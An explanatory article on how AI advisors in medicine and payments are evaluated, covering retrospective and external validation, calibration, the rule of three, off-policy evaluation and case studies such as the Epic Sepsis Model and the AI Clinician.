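# How much evidence an AI advisor needs before it influences real decisions

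## What an AI advisor is and what a test of one has to show

An AI advisor is an AI system whose recommendations or predictions feed into a decision that a person makes or a machine carries out. Doctors use such systems to help diagnose and prescribe, judges to help rule on bail, and companies to help decide whom to pay and when. Anyone who puts one into use has to decide beforehand how much testing it needs and what kind. Medicine has tested advisors for longer and in more detail than other fields, so most of the evidence is medical.

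A hospital sepsis alert is a typical AI advisor. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of the medical-records software that many US hospitals run, computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. Once the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts the clinician to consider starting treatment (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the model's second version, according to company figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

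A chatbot that someone at home asks about a bad headache is also an advisor, and here no professional reviews the advice before the person decides what to do.

The third example comes from *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems* (2025), a Bank of Canada paper describing experiments in which ChatGPT's reasoning model managed cash in a simulated version of the system banks use to pay one another. The model recommended which payments to send immediately and which to hold back so that the cash reserve would not run out. Such a system becomes an AI agent when it can also act through tools, such as by making the payment itself. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026) reported in November that some agents now do this, although small businesses were more interested in having AI keep track of their bills than in having it pay them. An agent's authority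 is the set of actions it may take without a person approving each one.

### Three claims that need different evidence

A developer who reports that an advisor works may mean that its output is correct, that its output stays correct where people will use it, or that people make better decisions because of it. Good evidence for one of these claims does not establish the other two.

*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model's accuracy in one group of patients can fail to hold in another. Some models detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers need an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much, to check whether these models are right, so they can score them only on patients who had both tests. But the models would be most useful for patients who were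 never sent for the scan. The disease is not equally common in the two groups, so the share of alarms that are correct in one group does not apply to the other.

An AI advisor can give correct answers without improving the decisions of the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use. Working alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%.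 They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming a condition, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times theirs.

The transcripts suggest where the correct answers were lost. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Users then left many of the chatbots' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may get more information from users. But a higher score on the written scenarios would not show whether they do, because 94.9% was already close to the maximum.

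Joshi and colleagues conclude that an advisor is an intervention, much like a drug. It should be judged by how the actions it changes affect patients, which a score on old records does not measure.

### Five tiers of evidence

Each kind of test that an advisor can pass is an evidence tier. In rough order of closeness to real use:

1. Retrospective validation scores the advisor on records of cases that are already over.
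2. External validation scores it on cases from places, periods or populations that its builders did not use.
3. Silent mode runs it on live cases while hiding its output from the people who decide.
4. A simulation study tests it with modelled or acted patients, users or surroundings.
5. A randomized trial lets chance decide which live cases or decision-makers get the advisor, and compares the results.

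Silent mode and simulation could arguably go in either order. In silent mode, the advisor is tested on real patients, but nobody acts on its advice. A simulation can include people acting on the advice, though without real patients. The randomized trial is the most direct test of whether people decide better, because only there do people act on the advice with real patients.

### Measuring whether the output is correct

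Tuttle and colleagues studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area, with the alert set to fire at a score of 25. Scaled down to 1,000 stays and rounded, their results look like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| No alert | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the advisor flags, which is 20 of 33 here, or 62% before the counts were rounded. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, which is 847 of 967, or 87.6%. A clinician who has just received an alert wants the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are right. Here it is 20 of 140, about 14%, or six false alerts for every true one. The percentage of correct calls is nearly useless for a rare condition, because an alert that never fired would be correct in 967 of 1,000 stays, while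 this one is correct in 867.

Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on how common the condition is. If the number of sepsis cases rose from 33 to 100 per 1,000 while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, that share would rise from 14% to about 36%. An advisor's alerts can therefore be considerably more or less likely to be correct in a new hospital, even if its sensitivity and specificity don't change.

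Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) measures performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random case with the condition than to a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The sepsis model had an AUC of 0.86.

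Because the AUC measures only ranking, halving every score would not change it, but it would change the model's calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it puts at 20% risk turn out to have the condition. The sepsis score is not a probability. Only 14.5% of the stays that reached 25 or more involved sepsis, so a doctor who read "25" as a one-in-four chance would badly overestimate the risk. The meaning of a given score also varies between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the four that Wong and colleagues studied would have needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37, even after each had tuned the model on its own patients. Guidance on testing often omits calibration. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026), a review of 46 frameworks, found that only 15.9% provided for measures such as predictive values or calibration.

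The model's measured accuracy also depends on what is counted. The table counts hospital stays, but the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, and clinicians see the resulting alerts. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also scored it hour by hour, checking whether a high recent score preceded sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts rose from six to 24 for every true one. When they also assumed that staff would mute the alert for eight hours after it fired, the AUC fell to 0.53. They argue that counting by stay overstates the model's accuracy because, for patients with sepsis, it keeps only the scores from the hours just before onset, and staff don't know in advance which hours those are. Hour-by-hour counting also involves arbitrary choices, such as the eight-hour window, but it is closer to what staff would experience.

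### Measuring whether people decide better

A process measure scores how someone made or recorded a decision, while an outcome measure records what then happened to the person affected. Process measures are quicker and cheaper to collect, so trials rely on them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a stroke trial in which automated reading of brain scans, together with a messaging system, brought forward the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes. The trial was large enough to detect the time saved but too small to show whether patients recovered better. In colonoscopy, an AI that points out suspicious tissue raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Finding more growths probably helps, but much of the gain was in small ones. Neither of the two colonoscopy trials in the review measured how many people later developed or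 died of bowel cancer, so they don't show how large the benefit is.

People also change their behaviour when they see advice, and one such change is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. In the clearest experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. On those 12, the rate of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced, which shows that expertise protects people only partly. No system in clinical use is wrong that often, and no patient's care depended on the readings, so these figures don't show how large the effect would be in a clinic.

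An advisor can also mislead by failing to flag a problem. In a small eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers looked at scans on which the AI had missed a cancer. Their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI's prompts and 39% with them. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the advisor's mistakes should therefore measure how many they catch while using it.

### What a clean record proves

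Suppose an advisor handles n cases and nobody records a harm. The true rate of harm per case, p, may still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that the run leaves plausible, set that chance to one in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which says that after n clean cases, the true rate of harm is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rate could still be as high as 1 in 100 after 300 clean cases, 1 in 1,000 after 3,000, and 1 in 10,000 after 30,000.

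For very small samples the exact bound is safer. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give it as 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of trials and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. They warn against treating a few clean trials as a sign of harmlessness. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models. Ruling out a 1% rate with 95% confidence takes 299 clean trials. Clean trials provide much weaker evidence about rarer harms. For example, 520 clean trials multiply the odds that the rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by only 0.77, where a factor of 1 would be no evidence.

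This calculation assumes that reviewers notice every harm. If they catch only a fraction s, the chance that a case produces a recorded harm is p × s. The equation then becomes (1 − ps)^n = 0.05, and the bound rises to about 3/(ns).

| Clean cases | Every harm noticed | Half noticed | One in ten noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

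The last column is plausible. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, suggests multiplying observed cases by up to ten to allow for under-reporting. Multiplying a count of zero still gives zero, so the correction has to be applied to n, in the denominator. Vets make a similar correction when they certify a population of animals free of disease, and the formulas in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* allow for tests that miss some infected animals.

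The value of s depends heavily on the kind of error. *For the record*, a review of speech-recognition software that drafts notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, which would put s near 0.9. It adds that omissions are harder to spot, since the checker has to recognise that something is absent. If reviewers did no better than the breast-screening readers did with the AI's prompts on, s would be about 0.4, and 3,000 clean cases would bound the rate at roughly 0.26% instead of 0.1%. In a trial that lasts weeks, s is close to zero for harms that take months to appear.

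The other assumption is that the cases are independent, which AI advisors may not meet because a model tends to repeat a mistake whenever the same circumstances recur. If 3,000 cases all come from one clinic where those circumstances never arise, the test will show no errors but won't measure how the model handles them. Clustered cases provide less information than the same number of independent cases, by a factor statisticians call the design effect. The bound also applies only to cases like the ones tested and to the version of the software that handled them.

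### How much is enough

No single value of n is enough for every advisor, because the tolerable rate of harm depends on how serious the harm is. In a review of ways to show that cattle are free of a disease, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describe a standard called the expected cost of error, which is the probability of wrongly declaring a herd healthy multiplied by the damage that would follow. The same calculation works for payments. An agent with 3,000 clean cases behind it, all properly checked, might still misdirect one payment in 1,000, which is ten a month for a firm that makes 10,000 payments a month. Those ten mistakes would take some staff time to fix if the firm can recall the money the same afternoon, but they may be ruinous if the transfers are large and final.

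The last consideration is how well people do without the advisor. Sánchez cites an estimate that about 5% of US adult outpatients, some 12 million people a year, experience a diagnostic error. An advisor that cut this to 2% would be worth having, even though there would still be 600 errors among 30,000 patients. For a payments office whose clerks misdirect one transfer in 100,000, a 2% error rate would be a disaster, and it would take about 300,000 payments without an error to show that an agent was no worse than the clerks.

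## Retrospective validation: scoring the advisor on past cases

Retrospective validation is the cheapest tier, and most advisors start there. A developer collects records of finished cases and sets some of them aside before building the model, because a model can memorise the cases it learned from. The developer then runs the model on the set-aside records with the outcomes removed and compares its output with what happened. No patient is at risk, and the work can take days rather than years. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a set of checks for medical advisors, says that developers usually clear such systems on a single accuracy figure from this kind of test.

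Question-and-answer benchmarks for language models belong to the same tier. Someone writes exam questions or case descriptions with an answer key, hides the key from the model and counts how many of its answers match. The written scenarios that Bean and colleagues gave to chatbots working alone were one such benchmark. Keeping test cases out of the training data is harder with a language model, because it learns from a large part of the public internet, which may include the questions and their answers. The person who writes a case has also already picked out the facts that matter, which is a good part of a doctor's job in a clinic.

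### Traces of the doctor's own suspicion

A hospital record describes the patient's condition and also shows what the staff were thinking. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate test and perhaps antibiotics, and the record includes the time of each order. A model that uses those orders can predict sepsis because a doctor already suspects it.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model. The model's AUC was 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they left out predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. Staff activity alone carries a lot of information. Across about 42.9 million hospital stays, models that used only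 administrative data and the care team's activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to the published results of models that used the full record.

Ordinary data leakage is a different fault, in which a test gives the model information that did not exist at the time of the prediction, such as a diagnosis code that staff entered at discharge. A careful check of the timestamps will find it. That check won't flag a lactate order that was already in the record when the model ran, even though an alert that depends on the order reaches a doctor who is already worried.

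Yang and colleagues recommend choosing an observable sign of suspicion, such as the first culture order, and scoring only the predictions that come before it. Scored this way, the updated Epic model's AUC by hospital stay fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, so not every model has this fault and developers have to check each one. The early model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47 does not measure exactly how much of its performance came from the doctors' suspicions, because cutting the records short also changes which patients and hours remain in the test.

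### Labels that record what was done

The hidden answer used to score an advisor can be wrong. Records seldom establish whether a patient truly had sepsis, so researchers infer it from what the staff did. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, counted more than 900,000 intensive-care patients as free of sepsis because staff had not given them antibiotics or had not sent a sample for culture. That inference is surely right for most of those patients, but a patient whose sepsis every doctor missed would be in the same group. The scoring would then count an alert for that patient as a false alarm and mark a model correct for repeating the doctors' mistake.

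Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a widely used risk score that did large-scale harm because it was built on the wrong label. Its developers wanted to find patients who needed extra care, and they used healthcare spending as the measure of need. Spending is a poor measure of need because it is lower for people who have trouble getting care. As a result, the score systematically steered Black patients away from the programmes meant to help. Standard accuracy checks could not have caught this, because the score was well calibrated for spending within each group.

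### The missing hard cases

A test set can lack the cases that matter most. Joshi and colleagues discuss heart-disease models that nobody can score on patients who never had the scan.

An average score can hide weaker performance on hard cases, even when the test set includes them. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a model that recommends sepsis treatment, using data from 6,928 past patients. Overall, the estimated value of the model's recommendations was 2.97 points higher than that of the doctors' actual decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61), on a scale that combines survival with changes in how ill the patient was. The model scored 1.43 points lower than the doctors among patients with a wide range of reasonable treatments, and 2.98 points lower among those with abnormal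 readings in several organ systems. Both of those confidence intervals include zero, so the model may be no worse than doctors in complex cases. But compared with the doctors, it did significantly worse in these cases than in the remaining ones, and complex cases are where doctors most want help, since guidelines already cover the simple ones.

### How an accurate model can do harm

Even if a test set has none of these faults, the score measures only how well the model predicts what happened under the old treatment, and a hospital that acts on the predictions changes the treatment.

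van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that acting on a model can harm patients while the model goes on looking accurate. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing, and then treats only the patients with a good forecast. Fast-growing tumours carry a worse forecast, but they also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withdraws the treatment from exactly the patients whom it was helping.

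An invented example shows what happens to the AUC. Of 200 patients, 100 have slow-growing tumours and get no benefit from radiotherapy. The other 100 have fast-growing tumours, and radiotherapy raises their survival from 20% to 40%.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing (treated both times) | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors, fast-growing (treated only before) | 40 | 20 |
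| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, and the AUC goes up because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. Anyone at the hospital monitoring accuracy would conclude that the model was doing better than expected.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC will stay the same or rise in this way if everyone used to get the treatment, the treatment makes nobody worse off, and the mix of patients doesn't change. The new rule is also harmful if the patients who lose the treatment were benefiting from it. In their numerical experiments, the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effect. The AUC can also fall because the model helped patients. If doctors give a preventive drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack and the drug works, many of the predicted heart attacks never occur. A hospital that dropped the model because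 its AUC fell would lose that benefit.

A calibration check also can't show whether a model helps or harms patients. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them now survive, so the model would fail the check. The heart-attack model would fail too, because its patients were doing better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because either nobody's treatment changed or the change made no difference to the outcome.

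Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved these results mathematically, without patient data, for a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a treatment that either everybody or nobody used to receive. How often this happens in hospitals is unknown. But it could happen, since doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients who are likely to do badly.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes another hypothetical case, involving ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs. If hospitals refuse ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, some people who have had stem-cell transplants will lose access to it, and their survival may get worse. Better machines might later have saved them, but nobody would find out. A developer who revalidated the model on the new records would find its low survival predictions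 confirmed. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This helps somewhat but leaves less data to learn from.

### Estimating the value of advice nobody followed

When an advisor recommends treatments instead of predicting outcomes, the record may not show how patients would have fared under its recommendations, because the doctor may have chosen differently. Off-policy evaluation tries to get around this by focusing on cases in which the doctor did what the advisor would have recommended.

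A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each treatment for a patient in a given state. Each decision in the record gets a weight:

w = probability of the treatment under the new policy / probability under the old policy

When a record contains several decisions, its weight is the product of these ratios. In the most common version, the estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average of the outcomes, Σ(w × outcome) / Σw. Suppose doctors give a drug to one in four patients with a certain condition, and the new policy always gives it. The records of patients who got the drug then have a weight of 1/0.25 = 4, and the others have a weight of zero. The average outcome among patients who got the drug approximates what would have happened if all of them had received it, but only if the record contains everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the outcome. If doctors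 reserved the drug for patients who looked worse in ways nobody recorded, the estimate will make the drug seem less useful than it is.

Uneven weights also reduce the amount of information in the data. The effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²

One hundred records of equal weight have an effective sample size of 100. If one record has a weight of 50 and fifty others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 100² / 2,550, or about 4. Those 51 patients provide roughly as much information as four equally weighted patients.

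The problem is much worse for long records, because fewer of them match the advisor's recommendations at every step. If the advisor and the doctors agree on 80% of steps, and agreement at each step is independent of the others, only 0.8^10, or about 11%, of ten-step records match throughout. If the advisor recommends exactly one treatment at each step, the other 89% get a weight of zero, so their outcomes don't affect its score. At 20 steps, only about 1% of records match throughout.

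Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured how much real data can be used to score a new policy. They trained an algorithm to choose doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels, for sepsis patients every four hours. Of 3,855 patients in the test set, only 25 on average had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

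They then scored a policy of never treating anyone, and under one standard estimator it scored higher than the doctors. The only records that match this policy are those of patients who never needed either drug, and most of those patients survive.

Researchers sometimes use a simpler but no safer check, plotting the death rate against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the algorithm recommended. Gottesman and colleagues found that even a policy that picked doses at random produced a U-shaped curve with the fewest deaths at a gap of zero, a pattern that looks like good evidence for an algorithm. Most of the recommended doses were so small on the scale of the plot that the curve showed little more than that sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often.

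### The AI Clinician

The best-known use of these methods came five months later. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built a system that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses. They sorted each patient's condition, in four-hour blocks, into one of 750 states and allowed 25 dose combinations. Then they applied reinforcement learning, which searches for the sequence of actions with the best expected final result. They scored survival as +100 and death as −100.

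They tested the system on 79,073 admissions at 128 US hospitals, after excluding about a quarter of eligible patients, partly because of missing or poor data. The off-policy estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. They also plotted deaths against the gap between the doctors' doses and the recommended ones, and found that mortality was lowest where the two matched. Komorowski, Celi and their colleague Aldo Faisal had all helped write the earlier warning about both methods.

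If we ignore the discount that such models apply to later outcomes, a score of v corresponds to a mortality of (100 − v)/200. The estimate therefore implies a mortality of about 22% for the doctors and 8% for the AI Clinician, a cut of nearly two-thirds. The team later registered a hospital study, Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, and there put the likely relative reduction in deaths at 10%.

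In a critique published in early 2019, Jeter and colleagues reported that a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the doctors in most of their runs. They argued that the same bias towards healthy patients had inflated the AI Clinician's score. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed about the no-drug policy but denied that the bias explained their own result. They pointed out that the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, whereas a system whose score came from untreated patients would mostly recommend no treatment. They added, fairly, that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, so the critique could not show that the original result failed to reproduce.

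The rest of the defence is weaker. The policy that Gottesman and colleagues tested recommended plenty of drugs and still matched mainly short, easy stays. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This shows that the advice was not bizarre, but it doesn't provide much data, because an action that doctors take 5% of the time will match at two steps in a row in about one record in 400. In their reply, they concede that little can be inferred where the two policies differ, and that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

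No prescriber had seen the AI Clinician's suggestions, because the patients had left hospital before the system existed. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, a 2020 review, still reported lower mortality "when prescribers followed the AI Clinician's suggestions".

The developers then examined safety in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which defined four plainly dangerous decisions, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. Doctors had made one of the four at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079 points, and a version retrained with penalties for those decisions at 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors. This is useful evidence, though the doctors may have had reasons for some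 of their choices that are missing from the records.

The off-policy scores in the same paper are harder to believe. The original system scored 99.5, the safer one 90 and the doctors 0. If this is the 2018 scale, a score of 0 means that half the patients died, but 90-day mortality in the original data from the same source was 18.9%.

Tests on live patients have been small. The registered hospital study was meant to run the system on 15 patients without doctors seeing it. A follow-up, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, was meant to show the system to doctors in 2023, with 64 participants. A June 2026 copy of the registry lists the follow-up's status as unknown.

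Sivaraman and colleagues then used their own sepsis model to test how physicians respond to advice, which a retrospective score leaves out. They gave 228 US critical-care physicians written descriptions of complex cases, for which five experts had rated every possible treatment. Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Always following the model's single recommendation would have reduced this to 31.8%. Physicians who saw that recommendation reached 56.3%, often by choosing a dose close to the suggested one. The gain over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, and the measure was expert opinion rather than survival. But physicians who saw the advice clearly did better than they would have by always following it, and a calculation that assumes they follow it could not have predicted this.

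### Rejecting bad systems cheaply

Retrospective tests are much better at exposing a bad advisor than at proving that an advisor is good. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their algorithms tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment looked better because there was little evidence against it. An intensive-care doctor can spot that error by reading the recommendations. The researchers also reran one simple algorithm four times on the same data, changing only its random starting point, and the new versions agreed with the original on just 26% of treatments. A hospital can reject a system without a trial if its advice depends that heavily on chance.

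Bellibatlu and colleagues ran several such checks on existing datasets. On 99,492 records from US hospitals, their model gave nearly the same output when they encoded the same patient differently. But its AUC differed by 0.262 between demographic groups, and moving the alert threshold reversed up to 49.1% of its decisions. In a 2024 health survey that had dropped its questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol, moving the threshold reversed up to 64.2% of decisions. The overall AUC showed none of these problems.

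However, a poor result is not always a reason to reject the advisor. A recommendation to leave very low blood pressure untreated is alarming even in a retrospective test. A slightly lower AUC is weaker grounds for rejection, because when labels are based on what doctors did, a model that detects sepsis they missed is marked wrong.

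## External validation: scoring it on other places, periods and people

A good score on records held out from training shows that a model works for patients like those it learned from. External validation checks whether it also works for other patients. Distribution shift is the statistical term for any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it handles in use. Some shifts are harmless, while others ruin one measure of performance without affecting the rest.

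### What changes from one hospital to the next

| What changes | What it mainly damages |
|---|---|
| How common the condition is | Positive predictive value and calibration |
| How much patients differ from one another | AUC |
| Scanners, tests and note-taking habits | Calibration, and the AUC if the model relied on them |
| How staff code the diagnosis | Every measure, because the answer key changes |
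| How doctors treat the condition | Calibration, because similar patients now do better or worse |

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues collect examples of most of these. In a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUC was 0.76 in the data the developers had used and 0.64 on new patients. About a third of that drop came from the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder for any model to tell apart.

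A model's accuracy can depend more on the equipment than on the patients. One model detected fractures in hip X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain and recent falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the doctor's order, it dropped to 0.52, close to guessing. The model had probably learned which machines and orders were associated with fractures, and another hospital may use its machines differently.

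Recording habits vary even between colleagues. Among 40 clinicians who examined patients with ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0% to 20%, partly because the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A hospital that measures more carefully than the developer did can also get worse predictions, because the model's weights were fitted to cruder measurements.

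### The same model, two hospitals

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and two hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients.

| | 10% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 10 |
| True alerts | 80 | 8 |
| False alerts | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 80/170 = 47% | 8/107 = 7.5% |

The arithmetic is easier to carry around in odds. An alert multiplies the odds that a patient has the condition by

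sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

which is 0.8/0.1 = 8 here. At the first hospital the odds go from 1:9 to 8:9, and at the second from 1:99 to 8:99. For the second hospital's alerts to be right 47% of the time, the multiplier would have to be 88. With the same sensitivity, that takes a specificity of about 99.1%.

A hospital can do this calculation before it buys anything, but the result is accurate only if the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same there as where it was tested, and often they aren't. Wong and colleagues tested the updated Epic Sepsis Model at four health systems, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases at each. At the system with the least sepsis (1.8% of the stays analysed), 20% of alerts were right, compared with 13% at the University of Michigan, where 4.1% of stays involved sepsis. The first system's higher specificity (96%, compared with 83% at Michigan)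 more than made up for its lower prevalence.

### Places, periods and subgroups

Geographic validation tests a model at other sites, while temporal validation tests it on later patients at the same sites. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, shows why the date matters. Researchers checked it on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and actual mortality was 2.8%. Surgery had improved while surgeons took on older patients, whom the model scored as riskier. The AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so checking it alone would have missed the problem. Van Calster and colleagues find that calibration often worsens more than the AUC when the place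 or period changes.

Subgroup validation breaks one set of results down by age, sex, race or illness. In the Boston-area hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34. Based on prevalence alone, alerts about the older patients should have been right much more often than alerts about the younger ones.

| | Under 34 | Over 69 |
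|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Sensitivity | 35.2% | 67.1% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 67.8% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 22.9% | 13.7% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The model rarely raised an alert about a young patient, so each alert was stronger evidence of sepsis, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the young patients who had sepsis. Among patients over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases, the AUC was well below the overall 0.86. Some of that overall figure probably came from ranking old patients above young ones, which a nurse can do from their ages alone.

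Subgroups often have too little data. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group, and the under-34s had only 54 cases of sepsis.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known external validation of an AI advisor tested a version of Epic's sepsis prediction model that the company has since replaced. Epic released that version in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

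Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan then tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, roughly double the rate among all stays. In only 183 of the 843 cases it caught had the patient not received antibiotics in time, so about one in every 38 flagged stays involved a patient who might have gained from the alert.

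The gap between Epic's figures and 0.63 can't be attributed to the change of hospital alone, because the Michigan team also changed how sepsis was defined and which scores counted. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which differ between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official US ones and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had studied a question of little use to a hospital.

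Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms. It would, but the model would then miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and changing the threshold doesn't change the AUC.

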